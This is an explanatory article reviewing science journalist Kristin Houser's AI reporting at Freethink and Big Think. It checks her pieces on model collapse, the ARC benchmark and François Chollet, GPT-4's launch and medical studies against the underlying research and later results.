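# Kristin Houser's journalism on artificial intelligence at Freethink

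## Kristin Houser, Freethink and her AI articles

Kristin Houser is a science and technology journalist based in Pittsburgh. She wrote for the technology news site Futurism in the late 2010s, had joined the online magazine Freethink by about the end of 2020, and later became its managing editor. She regularly covers artificial intelligence, along with spaceflight, medicine, energy and robotics. Her AI articles began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and continued through the boom that followed. She writes for general readers, and in most of these articles she reports what other people have found, built, sold or warned about, rarely giving her own opinions.

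### From Futurism to Big Think

According to *Kristin Houser*, her Freethink author page, she was a staff writer for Futurism, launched a music blog in Los Angeles and wrote several animated and live-action web series before joining Freethink. NBC News, RealClearDefense and the World Economic Forum's Agenda have featured her articles, and Stephen Colbert once discussed one on *The Late Show*. Freethink mentions no training in science or engineering, so her AI articles are the work of a generalist reporter, and the reliability of their technical claims depends mostly on her sources.

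One of her Futurism pieces is headlined "See the Translation Tech Lawmakers Say 'Threatens Democracy' in Action". Futurism lists it under artificial intelligence. According to the summary there, the company Synthesia had released a video of its AI dubbing software, and the same technology could make it easy for others to create deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people. The listing has no date, but the next story on it is about a very large image-generating network that Google DeepMind presented in September 2018, so Houser's piece probably comes from the last months of that year. The headline pairs a company's demonstration with a worry attributed to lawmakers. One headline is weak evidence of a habit, but her later work also pairs demonstrations with other people's worries.

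Houser became managing editor no earlier than about December 2024, and she wrote most of her AI coverage as a staff writer. An older version of Freethink's *Kristin Houser* page still lists her as a staff writer, and the stories under her name include a countdown of the top space stories of 2024. The biographies on her older stories don't show when she was promoted, because Freethink attaches the current version to every page of her archive.

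Her current title is also unclear, since both Freethink and its sister publication, Big Think, call her their managing editor. Freethink does so on her author page. Big Think does so in the list of editorial leaders in *Our Mission*, which dates from 2026, and in *Kristin Houser*, which uses the same biography as Freethink with the publication's name changed.

The Big Think title is almost certainly the current one. In 2025, the parent company, Big Think Media, listed Freethink and Big Think as its two publications in *We’re reimagining media for a world defined by change*. The 2026 version of that page lists only Big Think. The earlier and later copies of Freethink's *Kristin Houser* have the same biography and the same ten newest stories. Big Think has newer work by her, including two pieces that aren't about AI, one on biotechnology in dystopian novels and the other on the revival of Pasto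 varnish, a traditional craft.

Freethink and Big Think have had the same owner for years. An older version of Big Think's *Our Mission* described Big Think as the property of Freethink Media and gave its editors Freethink email addresses. Stephen Johnson, the managing editor then, is now executive editor. Freethink Media is now called Big Think Media. According to the company's *Who We Are*, its board includes chief executive Chandler Tuttle, his co-founder Dan Hayes, and Nick Dunn, who runs media investments at Stand Together, the philanthropic organization that the businessman Charles Koch founded.

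This shared ownership explains why so many of Houser's articles appear on both Freethink and Big Think. Big Think's *Kristin Houser* archive runs to at least 21 pages, and a good part of it is Freethink material. Some of the summaries still mention Freethink, including one for a feature in which "Freethink asks three different kinds of experts" to answer a question. An article under her name at Big Think may therefore be a Freethink reprint, sometimes with a different headline, and counting both versions overstates how much she wrote.

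### What Freethink publishes

Freethink covers technology and its effects on business and society. Big Think Media's *Explore the collision of technology, business, & society* names eight topics, starting with artificial intelligence and including energy, biotech, consumer technology and "the new space race". The company describes the audience as builders, technology enthusiasts and business leaders who want to learn about new developments early. It also makes documentaries and video interviews under the Freethink name, and it publishes opinion pieces by outside experts in a separate series, Freethink Voices. Arguments about AI ethics in that series are therefore the guest writers' views and not necessarily those of Houser, who is listed on the masthead.

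The magazine has always declared its outlook. In the older Big Think text, the owners wrote that "the daily news should inspire people to build a better world". They complained that most media ran on toxic politics and negativity, and said Freethink would focus on solutions. In 2025, the company similarly blamed "partisan arguments, negativity and fear" for making audiences cynical and scared. By 2026, Big Think's editors were writing more bluntly that the future "isn't something to fear" and that their site "is not a home for doomers, cynics, or know-it-alls".

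"Doomer" is a common, dismissive term in arguments about AI for people who expect the technology to end in catastrophe. Big Think doesn't mention AI in that passage and probably means pessimists in general. Still, a publication that recruits readers this way has told its writers something about tone. But mission statements are marketing, and in 2024, under the same owners, Houser published a feature with the pessimistic headline "'Model collapse' threatens to kill progress on generative AIs". The outlook is a reason to look closely at how she handles risk, though it's hard to say how much it matters for any one article.

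### News items and features

Houser's AI articles come in two main formats, and they need different kinds of checking.

The older format is the short news item, which covers one study, product or announcement. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Houser wrote "OpenAI just launched GPT-4 — and you may already be using it". GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), an AI trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Freethink's *Will GPTs swallow NFTs?*, which also summarizes other stories, sums up the item in one sentence: OpenAI had upgraded its popular chatbot with a new model just four months after releasing the chatbot. At about the same time, Houser reported that General Motors was developing a voice assistant with access to ChatGPT, and that Google was adding a writing assistant to Gmail and Docs. Google's assistant is generative AI, meaning AI that produces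 text, images, sound or video.

An item like this is only as reliable as its one source. If the source is a company's announcement, readers can check whether the product arrived and did what the company promised. If the source is an experiment, the details of the test matter more than the headline. In April 2024, for instance, Houser published "OpenAI's GPT-4 outperforms doctors in another new study". The meaning of such a result depends on which doctors took part and on which tasks. AI researchers often rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems, but a high score on one can be a poor guide to performance on other work.

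The second format is the long feature, which appears mainly in Future Explored, a weekly newsletter and column. Big Think Media describes each edition as a feature article with an infographic, covering the history of a technology and where it might go next. The summaries of Houser's features on Big Think's *Kristin Houser* page follow this pattern. One describes a feature on how solar power grew in the United States and where it is heading. Another reads: "Smart glasses have flopped before. AI could finally make them mainstream."

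Houser's headlines vary with the format. Those on news items mostly announce an event, as in "Microsoft unveils AI Copilot for its 365 apps". Those on features are questions ("What will it take for smart glasses to replace smartphones?"), name a trend ("How AI is rewriting Silicon Valley's relationship with the Pentagon"), or state one person's thesis, as in her best-known AI feature, "LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet". Houser uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean software with human-level intelligence. The headline attributes the claim to Chollet, an AI researcher, without committing Houser to it.

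Houser has more room in a feature and more to decide, including which experts to call, how much history to give and whether to end with a hopeful or a worried source. Checking a feature means asking whether each source said what she reports, and whether another reasonable choice of sources would have left readers with a different impression.

### The archive

Freethink gives no total for Houser's articles, but its archive of her work implies well over 1,500. The archive lists ten articles to a page, newest first, and page 157 of Freethink's *Kristin Houser* holds stories from around the start of 2021, including a preview of that year's space missions.

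Pages 4, 5, 6, 55, 106, 151 and 157 give a rough picture of what is in it. The dates below come from events in the headlines, and a title counts as about AI only if it names AI or a particular AI system.

| Archive page | Approximate date | Titles about AI | Another title on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | Turn of 2020–21 | None of the first seven | "Quantum teleportation demo sets new accuracy record" |
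| 151 | Early 2021 | None of the first six | "Diabetes drug shows promise as obesity treatment" |
| 106 | Turn of 2021–22 | None of the first five | "MIT is testing a levitating space rover" |
| 55 | March 2023 | Six of ten | "New material traps CO2 — and turns it into baking soda" |
| 6 | April 2024 | Three of the first six | "Brain implant for 'artificial vision' is still working after 2 years" |
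| 5 | Mid-2024 | Three of ten | "Solid-state batteries are finally making their way out of the lab" |
| 4 | Second half of 2024 | Three of ten | "America's plan to resurrect nuclear power" |

COVID-19 features prominently in Kristin Houser's Freethink archive from early 2021. The first six titles on one page include stories about a one-shot vaccine, a trial that deliberately infected volunteers and the search for a universal coronavirus vaccine. The equivalent page from a year later still opens with a story about a COVID-19 vaccine, newly authorized in India. AI doesn't appear in any of the eighteen titles sampled from this period, which suggests that it was not yet a daily beat, though the sample is too small to show that she ignored the subject.

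The jump to six in ten by March 2023 needs some discounting, because page 55 of Freethink's *Kristin Houser* archive covers weeks when OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were all announcing products. Almost any technology reporter's list would have tilted toward AI then. The sample from April 2024 is a slightly better guide, since no single launch dominates it. It includes Houser's articles on Moderna's use of OpenAI's technology, on GPT-4 and doctors, and on a dogfight between an AI and a human pilot in military jets.

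The page numbers also give a rough idea of her pace. About fifty pages separate the turn of 2020–21 from the turn of 2021–22, or some 500 stories in a year, nearly ten a week. From then until the spring of 2024, she averaged roughly eight or nine a week. The next five pages or so cover the rest of 2024 and part of 2025, so her pace fell to something like one or two a week. These estimates could be off by several pages, because every new story pushes the old ones further down the list and the copies of these pages come from different dates. An error of that size is far too small to explain the fall.

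Features replaced the news items. Page 5 of Freethink's *Kristin Houser* archive, from mid-2024, lists the Chollet article, the Pentagon article and "Perplexity, Google, and the battle for AI search supremacy". Page 4 lists the model collapse feature, "The AI chip startup that could take down Nvidia" and a piece on the future of fertility, "from artificial wombs to AI-assisted IVF". Later titles include "Flexport is using generative AI to create the 'holy grail' of shipping", "Has AI made 'learn to code' obsolete?" and "Arc Institute's new AI can read and write the code of life".

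Together, pages 4 and 5 and the two lists of later stories contain forty titles from this second period. Eleven are about AI, and six others belong to T-Minus, her column on space exploration, which began as a weekly roundup and had become monthly by 2025. The count of eleven is on the low side because AI also appears in features on other subjects, such as the smart glasses article and the feature on Google's investments in Africa, which covers AI education.

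Any account of Houser's AI journalism will lean on her features, which are more substantial and easier to discuss than her short items, but they are probably the smaller part of it by number. She published nearly 500 stories between March 2023 and April 2024. Even if only one in five concerned AI, a much lower share than in either sample from those months, that would be close to a hundred short items, several times the number of AI features she wrote in the following year.

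## Articles that report experiments in computing, medicine and biology

Houser's 2024 article "'Model collapse' threatens to kill progress on generative AIs" is a good one for checking how she handles an experiment, because it relies mainly on one study, which the researchers published in full. Other scientists have argued ever since about what the study means. The article also appears on Big Think under the same title.

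Houser begins with the shortage of good training data. Developers of generative AI need more and more of it, while publishers have begun asking for money or suing. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, had told the *Financial Times* that the web was too noisy and messy to supply what developers wanted. Some companies hoped to fill the gap with synthetic data, which is generated by AI rather than people. Houser then turns to a paper in *Nature* reporting that a model gets worse when it is trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models, a decline the researchers call model collapse.

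### The experiment

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another of the same size, and repeated the process up to the ninth generation.

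Houser describes this correctly and without jargon. She quotes one of the paper's prompts, a passage about medieval church towers, and two of the outputs. The model trained on real Wikipedia text produces a muddled but recognizable paragraph about churches. The ninth-generation model produces a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Houser calls this "pure gibberish", which is reasonable, although the words are English and the grammar is mostly correct.

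Ilia Shumailov, the paper's first author, told her the cause was like scanning a picture, printing the file, scanning the printout and repeating the process. The scanner and printer keep adding errors until the result no longer looks like the original. In the same way, the first model's mistakes become part of the second model's training data.

Rare things disappear first when models are trained on images that other models generated. Houser illustrates this with an example that Emily Wenger, a computer engineer at Duke University, gave in *Nature*. An image generator trained on many pictures of Golden Retrievers and few of Petit Basset Griffon Vendéens will draw too many Golden Retrievers. If a new model is trained on those pictures, its training data contains even fewer of the rare breed. Eventually the models draw only Golden Retrievers, and after enough rounds their pictures no longer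 look like dogs.

This happens even to a model that copies its training data perfectly. Suppose one dog picture in 1,000 shows the rare breed, and the model generates 1,000 pictures to train its successor. The chance that none of them shows the breed is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If none does, the breed cannot return, because the next model's training data doesn't include it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if this continues indefinitely, with each model learning only from the previous one's output, a simple model of this kind must end up producing only one item.

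### What the article left out

The average damage in the experiment was much milder than the jackrabbit example suggests. Shumailov and colleagues measured it as perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts real text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 20 corresponds roughly to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

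Before any fine-tuning, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the Wikipedia text. Shumailov and colleagues describe the effect of training on generated text as "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means a rise from 20 to 28, though they also give a score of 34 for the model trained on real text and don't explain the difference. If so, the later models' perplexity was 40% higher than the first's but still far below the untuned model's. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined the same experiment as reported in the 2023 preprint and found that perplexity rose, fell back, and settled at 12.5% to 50% above its starting level. The later models therefore still worked, though they sometimes produced absurd text.

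The paper also describes a second run, in which the researchers kept a random 10% of the original Wikipedia data in every generation. Performance then fell only slightly. Houser doesn't mention this run, and it's the most serious omission in her article, because a developer that has kept its old data can easily do the same. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, a brief explainer from the same year, covers the result in one sentence, so it wasn't too technical for a short piece.

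Houser tells her readers that the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, but not how small it was. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily repeat the work with larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to, citing carbon emissions. The model they tested therefore differed greatly from the commercial systems in her headline.

Part of the problem is that Shumailov is the only person in the article who spoke to Freethink. The other quotations come from the *Financial Times*, AFP and *Nature*, and nobody in the article doubts that the result applies to real products. His co-author Yarin Gal later told *Communications of the ACM* that model collapse was important but not the imminent disaster that some news coverage had described. He also said that collapse takes several rounds, each depending on the last, and that using synthetic data once, for instance to supplement scarce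 medical images, isn't dangerous.

### "Any amount" of synthetic data

Houser gives the article's broadest warning in her own words, writing that training on "any amount of synthetic data" could make an AI more likely to produce biased or flawed content, even without complete collapse. The *Nature* experiment can't support this because one run used only generated text after the first generation, the other used mostly generated text, and neither tested a small amount of generated text in a mainly human-written dataset.

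Better support came in October 2024, probably too late for Houser to use. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied regression, a simple form of prediction that they could analyze exactly. They found that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The error of a model trained only on real data keeps shrinking as more data is added, but if a fixed share *p* of the data is synthetic, an extra error of about *p*² × *D* remains, where *D* measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data.

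The formula makes the warning look less alarming. At 1% synthetic data, *p*² is one ten-thousandth, so the remaining error is a ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone. If the synthetic data match reality, *D* is zero and there is no penalty. Dohmatob and colleagues found similar effects in small language models, so the result isn't only theoretical. But "collapse" here means that more data eventually stops helping, which is much milder than a model producing nonsense about jackrabbits. Houser's "could" is defensible, but readers would still get an exaggerated idea of what a little synthetic data does.

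### Replacing human data and adding to it

Shumailov's comparison with scanning holds only if the original photograph is gone, because anyone who still has it can go back to it. Similarly, model collapse depends heavily on whether synthetic data replace the human data or are added to them.

The proofs in the *Nature* paper cover only the case where the newest model's output replaces all earlier training data. Shumailov and colleagues write the next training set as a mixture of the newest model's output, the previous generation's data and the original data, and for the proofs they set the last two shares to zero. That sentence originally had the wrong symbols, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed in *Author Correction*. On the web, however, people add AI text to what is already there, and the older human text mostly stays.

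*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases directly. The researchers posted it in April 2024, three months before the *Nature* paper appeared, so Houser could have used it. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation of models predicted real test stories less well. When the researchers kept the old stories and added the new ones, the later models did as well as the first or slightly better.

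The second group had more text to learn from, which might have explained its advantage. The researchers tested this by giving the replacement group equally large datasets made entirely of synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, but more slowly.

They also worked out why, using a chain of simple linear models. When new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations add ten times as much as one. When data accumulate, generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first, because its output is a shrinking share of the data. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from that number.

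This evidence also has limits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so even the "real" data in the experiment were synthetic. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates human faces, the version trained on accumulating data still got slowly worse, and details such as glasses seemed to vanish. They also mention contrary evidence from Martínez and colleagues, whose progressively worse pictures of flowers illustrate Houser's article. Martínez and colleagues found that an image model trained on a much smaller dataset deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

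Later theory does not rule out collapse either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse under standard assumptions, even as the human share of the data shrinks toward zero. It also describes artificial cases, outside those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. Avoiding collapse may still be expensive. Yunzhen Feng, who worked on *Strong Model Collapse*, told Communications of the ACM that careless mixing can mean paying for much more data and computing power to reach the same performance.

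Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions. In one case, two teams disagreed about a graph that showed an image model's error doubling by the fifth round and then leveling off. One team called this collapse because the model had got worse, while Gerstgrasser's team said it wasn't because the error had stopped growing. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both the accumulation study and this critique, so the two aren't independent, but the point about definitions holds whether or not they are right about collapse. Houser's warning about flawed content would hold under the mild definition, but her headline is accurate only if collapse is catastrophic, and the evidence for that comes from experiments that discard most or all of the human data.

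### Progress since 2024

Developers were already using synthetic data when Houser wrote. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* names Meta's Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 as model families that relied on it. Generative AI has kept improving. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one capability score, and the best models' score rose from about 145 in March 2025 to more than 158 a year later.

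Pretraining offers a more direct test. In this first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, so if synthetic text were degrading the data, the damage should appear here. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's internal record of its models' log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. OpenAI measured it after pretraining, using a sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of these figures for the independent evaluator METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) then presented Anthropic's own curve, which also falls.

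Houser's article came out in the middle of the slow stretch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that by this measure GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Nothing in the data connects the slow progress to synthetic text, though until the end of 2025 a reader of Houser's article who watched only this curve might have thought it confirmed the article. Over the same period, OpenAI's models improved a great deal through later stages of training. Mowshowitz also warns that the sample of code was small and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the scores.

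The forecast in the headline has failed. The acceleration of 2026 is very hard to reconcile with AI getting worse by training on its own output. But it doesn't show that synthetic data are harmless, since developers choose and filter their training data, perhaps partly because of the warnings. A fair test would compare models trained with and without synthetic data, and the OpenAI and Anthropic curves don't include that comparison.

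Later research supports Houser's starting point, that developers need better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training about 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. They consider it obvious that AI companies use synthetic data widely, but they didn't test how well it can stretch a limited supply of human text, which they call a crucial question.

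Press coverage has softened too. *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) reported on research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse. The 10% run had already produced some evidence of something similar in 2024.

### Medicine and biology

Houser's medical and biological stories cover AI that appears to work, so readers may take a narrow result for a broad one. For example, "OpenAI's GPT-4 outperforms doctors in another new study" was published in April 2024. According to the summary on Freethink, GPT-4 did better than junior doctors at deciding how to treat patients with eye problems. The headline doesn't mention that the doctors were junior or that the patients had eye problems. Junior doctors are still in training, and most patients with a serious eye condition would want a specialist, so outperforming junior doctors is little evidence that GPT-4 could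 replace specialists. By writing "another", Houser also presents the result as one of several similar successes, which makes it sound more general than one comparison in one branch of medicine can be.

The summary, which appears directly beneath the headline in the magazine's list of stories, includes what the headline omits. It also calls GPT-4 OpenAI's most powerful model, which it was at the time. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest.

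"Arc Institute's new AI can read and write the code of life", from 2025, is about Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of nearly 130,000 species. The Freethink summary compares it to AIs that generate text or images. The comparison with text is a good one because DNA is a long string of four chemical letters, and a model can learn which letters tend to follow which, much as an LLM does with words. "Read and write" is less precise, because a model can write a sequence that looks natural but does nothing useful in a living cell, and only laboratory tests can show whether it works. Readers could also easily mistake the number of species, which describes the training data, for a measure of how well the model performs.

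Freethink's feature on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, is weak evidence of how Houser writes about biology, because Freethink's list of AI stories doesn't name the feature's author. The feature has the usual shape of a Future Explored article, with a history going back more than a century and a hopeful look ahead to drug discovery. Its headline, "How Google's new AI could revolutionize medicine", is more cautious than the one about GPT-4 because of the word "could".

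## Articles built on interviews and company announcements

Houser's best-known AI feature relies on one researcher's opinion, which can be checked against later events. Freethink published *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* on August 3, 2024, according to Mind Matters (2024), which later quoted it. Chollet was known for creating Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark of grid puzzles. Two months before Houser's article, he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a contest offering more than $1 million to people whose AIs could solve the puzzles.

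### The argument

Houser starts by asking how anyone would recognize AGI. For decades the popular answer was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a human judge that it is human. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman "passed" by posing as a teenager, dodging questions and cracking jokes, but nobody thought it was intelligent enough to change the world. Developers then turned to difficult exams written for people, such as the bar exam, and to MMLU, a 2020 benchmark covering many school and professional subjects.

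An LLM may score well on an exam because its training text included the questions and answers, a problem called data contamination. Outsiders can seldom check for this because companies rarely publish their training data. Houser adds that scores can fall sharply when researchers reword the questions or use ones written after the model's training data ends.

ARC is meant to avoid this by making every puzzle new. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, each a "before" and an "after", and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to produce the "after". The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, with up to ten colors. Houser writes that one or two examples establish the pattern, though the puzzle pictured in her article has three. Remembering old answers helps little because each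 puzzle has a different rule and the organizers keep the final 100 puzzles secret.

The best AIs solved 20% of the puzzles in the early competitions and 34% by June 2024. One team had reached 43% around the time of publication, a figure Houser added in an update two days later. The $500,000 grand prize required 85%, about the same as the 84% she gives for most people. The AI scores match those in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical report on the benchmark's second version. The human figure is less certain. Chollet had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that average people scored about 85%, but the people tested were online workers, and Patel doubted that they were typical.

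Houser's argument also has a gap, because she gives no ARC score for any LLM. The 20% came from program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that reproduces the examples. Her figures therefore show that AI in general was bad at ARC, which is a poor reason to single out LLMs.

### Chollet's words and Houser's

Chollet told Houser that almost all current benchmarks "can be solved purely via memorization" and that ARC had stood the test of time. His harshest claim, made on Patel's podcast, was that OpenAI had set progress toward AGI back five to ten years by ending open publication of leading research and drawing everyone into LLMs.

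Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had used the phrase "dead end" in an interview with the Next Web, but it isn't in any of the Chollet quotations. Houser summarizes Chollet's view as LLMs being "unlikely" to lead to AGI, which is a weaker claim than her headline. She also speaks for herself more than usual, writing that chatbots "don't seem very intelligent" and that contamination "sure seems" to be affecting results. She concludes only that a better test could redirect the industry if Chollet and others are right.

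Houser also cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said he didn't think scaling up LLMs would lead to AGI. That is compatible with thinking that LLMs combined with something else would. Nobody in the article argues that LLMs might lead to AGI, although Patel had raised some objections in the interview Houser quotes. The omission matters more here than in a short news item, because the feature is about a disputed prediction and readers hear only one side.

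### ARC after 2024

Chollet's test didn't remain difficult for AI much longer. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 55.5%, and reasoning systems, which are LLMs trained further to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared late that year. ARC Prize, by then a nonprofit foundation, introduced a harder version in 2025 and another in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists commercial models' scores on all three versions, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 now has the highest or joint highest score on each.

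| Version | Introduced | Early score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC) | 2019 | 20%, 2020 competition | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 24%, 2025 competition | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5%, best model at launch | 100% |

The early scores on the first two versions come from competition entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, so they aren't strictly comparable with those of commercial models. But competition entries have now also passed 85%, the mark to beat in Houser's article. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams did so on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. It was the first time anyone had won the ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Reaching the mark took a little over two years, on harder puzzles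 than the ones Houser described.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without rules or a stated goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI scores 100% only if it finishes every level in no more actions than a person playing for the first time. The best verified score in early July 2026 was 7.78%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September.

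Astra scored 99.9% in one setup but only 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard one. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for this arrangement in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the settings give no hints about any game, so the result still shows a model learning unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. In the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra gets 70.3%, behind the 81.2% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

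### What survives of Chollet's case

His warning about memorization has held up best. A high test score can still mislead, even on ARC. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, described new forms of benchmark contamination and "knowledge-dependent overfitting", in which a model does well because its training covered similar material, even if it never saw the actual test.

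But memorization doesn't explain the later results well. The ARC Prize foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way and acknowledges that they didn't.

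Whether LLMs were a "dead end" depends on what counts as an LLM. If the term covers only models improved by adding size and training text, Chollet has a good case. Developers scaled up such models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC scores stayed around 34%. ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems a new technology "on par with the invention of LLMs", so their success seems to support his view. But a dead end usually means a road you have to back out of, and developers built reasoning systems directly on top of LLMs, so in that sense the headline was wrong.

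The winning methods also mix the two approaches that Houser's article contrasts. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Its agents, built on an open-source LLM, write programs to transform the grids, test them and revise the answers. This is a form of program synthesis, which Chollet recommended in 2024, with an LLM writing the programs.

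Chollet has since cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. This weakens the claim that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years, although that claim can't be tested. However, ARC Prize's post on Astra, which he reviewed before publication, describes the result as meaningful progress but not AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AIs can invent new ideas.

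ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so this isn't a change of standard. The Decoder reported at the time that Chollet argued a true AGI would eventually solve the games because ordinary people can. By that reasoning, a system that fails isn't AGI, but one that succeeds may or may not be. The test's weakness is that no score, however high, can show that Chollet was wrong about LLMs.

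### Product news

Houser's *OpenAI just launched GPT-4*, from March 2023, opens by calling the upgraded chatbot "smarter, safer, and capable of sight." The evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI and companies working with it. OpenAI supplied the exam results and the claims that GPT-4 was 40% more likely to produce factual content and 82% less likely to respond to forbidden requests. Microsoft said its Bing search engine already used the model. The praise comes from the head of Be My Eyes, a company that had early access to GPT-4 and was building a product on it.

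Houser credits most of these claims to their sources and questions one, Altman's statement that the model was "less biased". She points out that it wasn't clear how much less biased it was or how OpenAI had measured this. She could have asked a similar question about the 82% figure. OpenAI's detailed results showed that GPT-4 responded improperly to about 1% of forbidden requests, compared with about 5% for its predecessor, but on sensitive subjects such as self-harm the rate was still about 23%, down from 42%. The model was safer, but readers could easily have taken "safer" to mean more than these results showed.

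Houser mentions drawbacks, including false statements, weak filters and biased output, but mostly as background about the older ChatGPT. She notes only near the end that OpenAI itself calls GPT-4 flawed, while Fortune (2023) mentioned the new model's tendency to invent facts in its second paragraph. She also says readers may already have tried GPT-4 through Bing, but doesn't mention that Bing's chatbot had been behaving erratically, which The Conversation covered in its assessment of the model. The article got the name of OpenAI's chief executive wrong until Freethink corrected it in August.

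Houser's 2023 article on the GPT-4 launch and her 2024 Chollet feature both include an OpenAI bar chart comparing GPT-4's exam results with GPT-3.5's. The first uses the chart to support calling GPT-4 "smarter", while the second uses it to illustrate the kind of score that may reflect memorization. Houser had better evidence and more space in 2024, but whether GPT-4 had already seen the exam questions was just as relevant at the launch.

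"New voice cloning AI lets 'you' speak multiple languages", which she published soon afterward, is about VALL-E X, a Microsoft system that imitates a person's voice in another language. The headline mentions only the benefit. Microsoft warned that people could misuse the system to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. Its researchers assumed in their experiments that the speaker had agreed to the cloning, and they recommended a way to confirm consent before wider use. They also cautioned that the quality of the imitation depended on the recording. With products like this, a reporter can find serious drawbacks in the company's own material without interviewing critics.

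### "Learn to code"

*Has AI made "learn to code" obsolete?*, Houser's 2025 feature for Freethink, is built around an interview with Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects and sells the coding assistant Copilot. Dohmke answers no. He expects "learn to code" to become "learn to prompt", a skill he would start teaching in elementary school. He also expects millions of people to make small apps for themselves, while professional engineers, who still need to understand code, take on harder problems.

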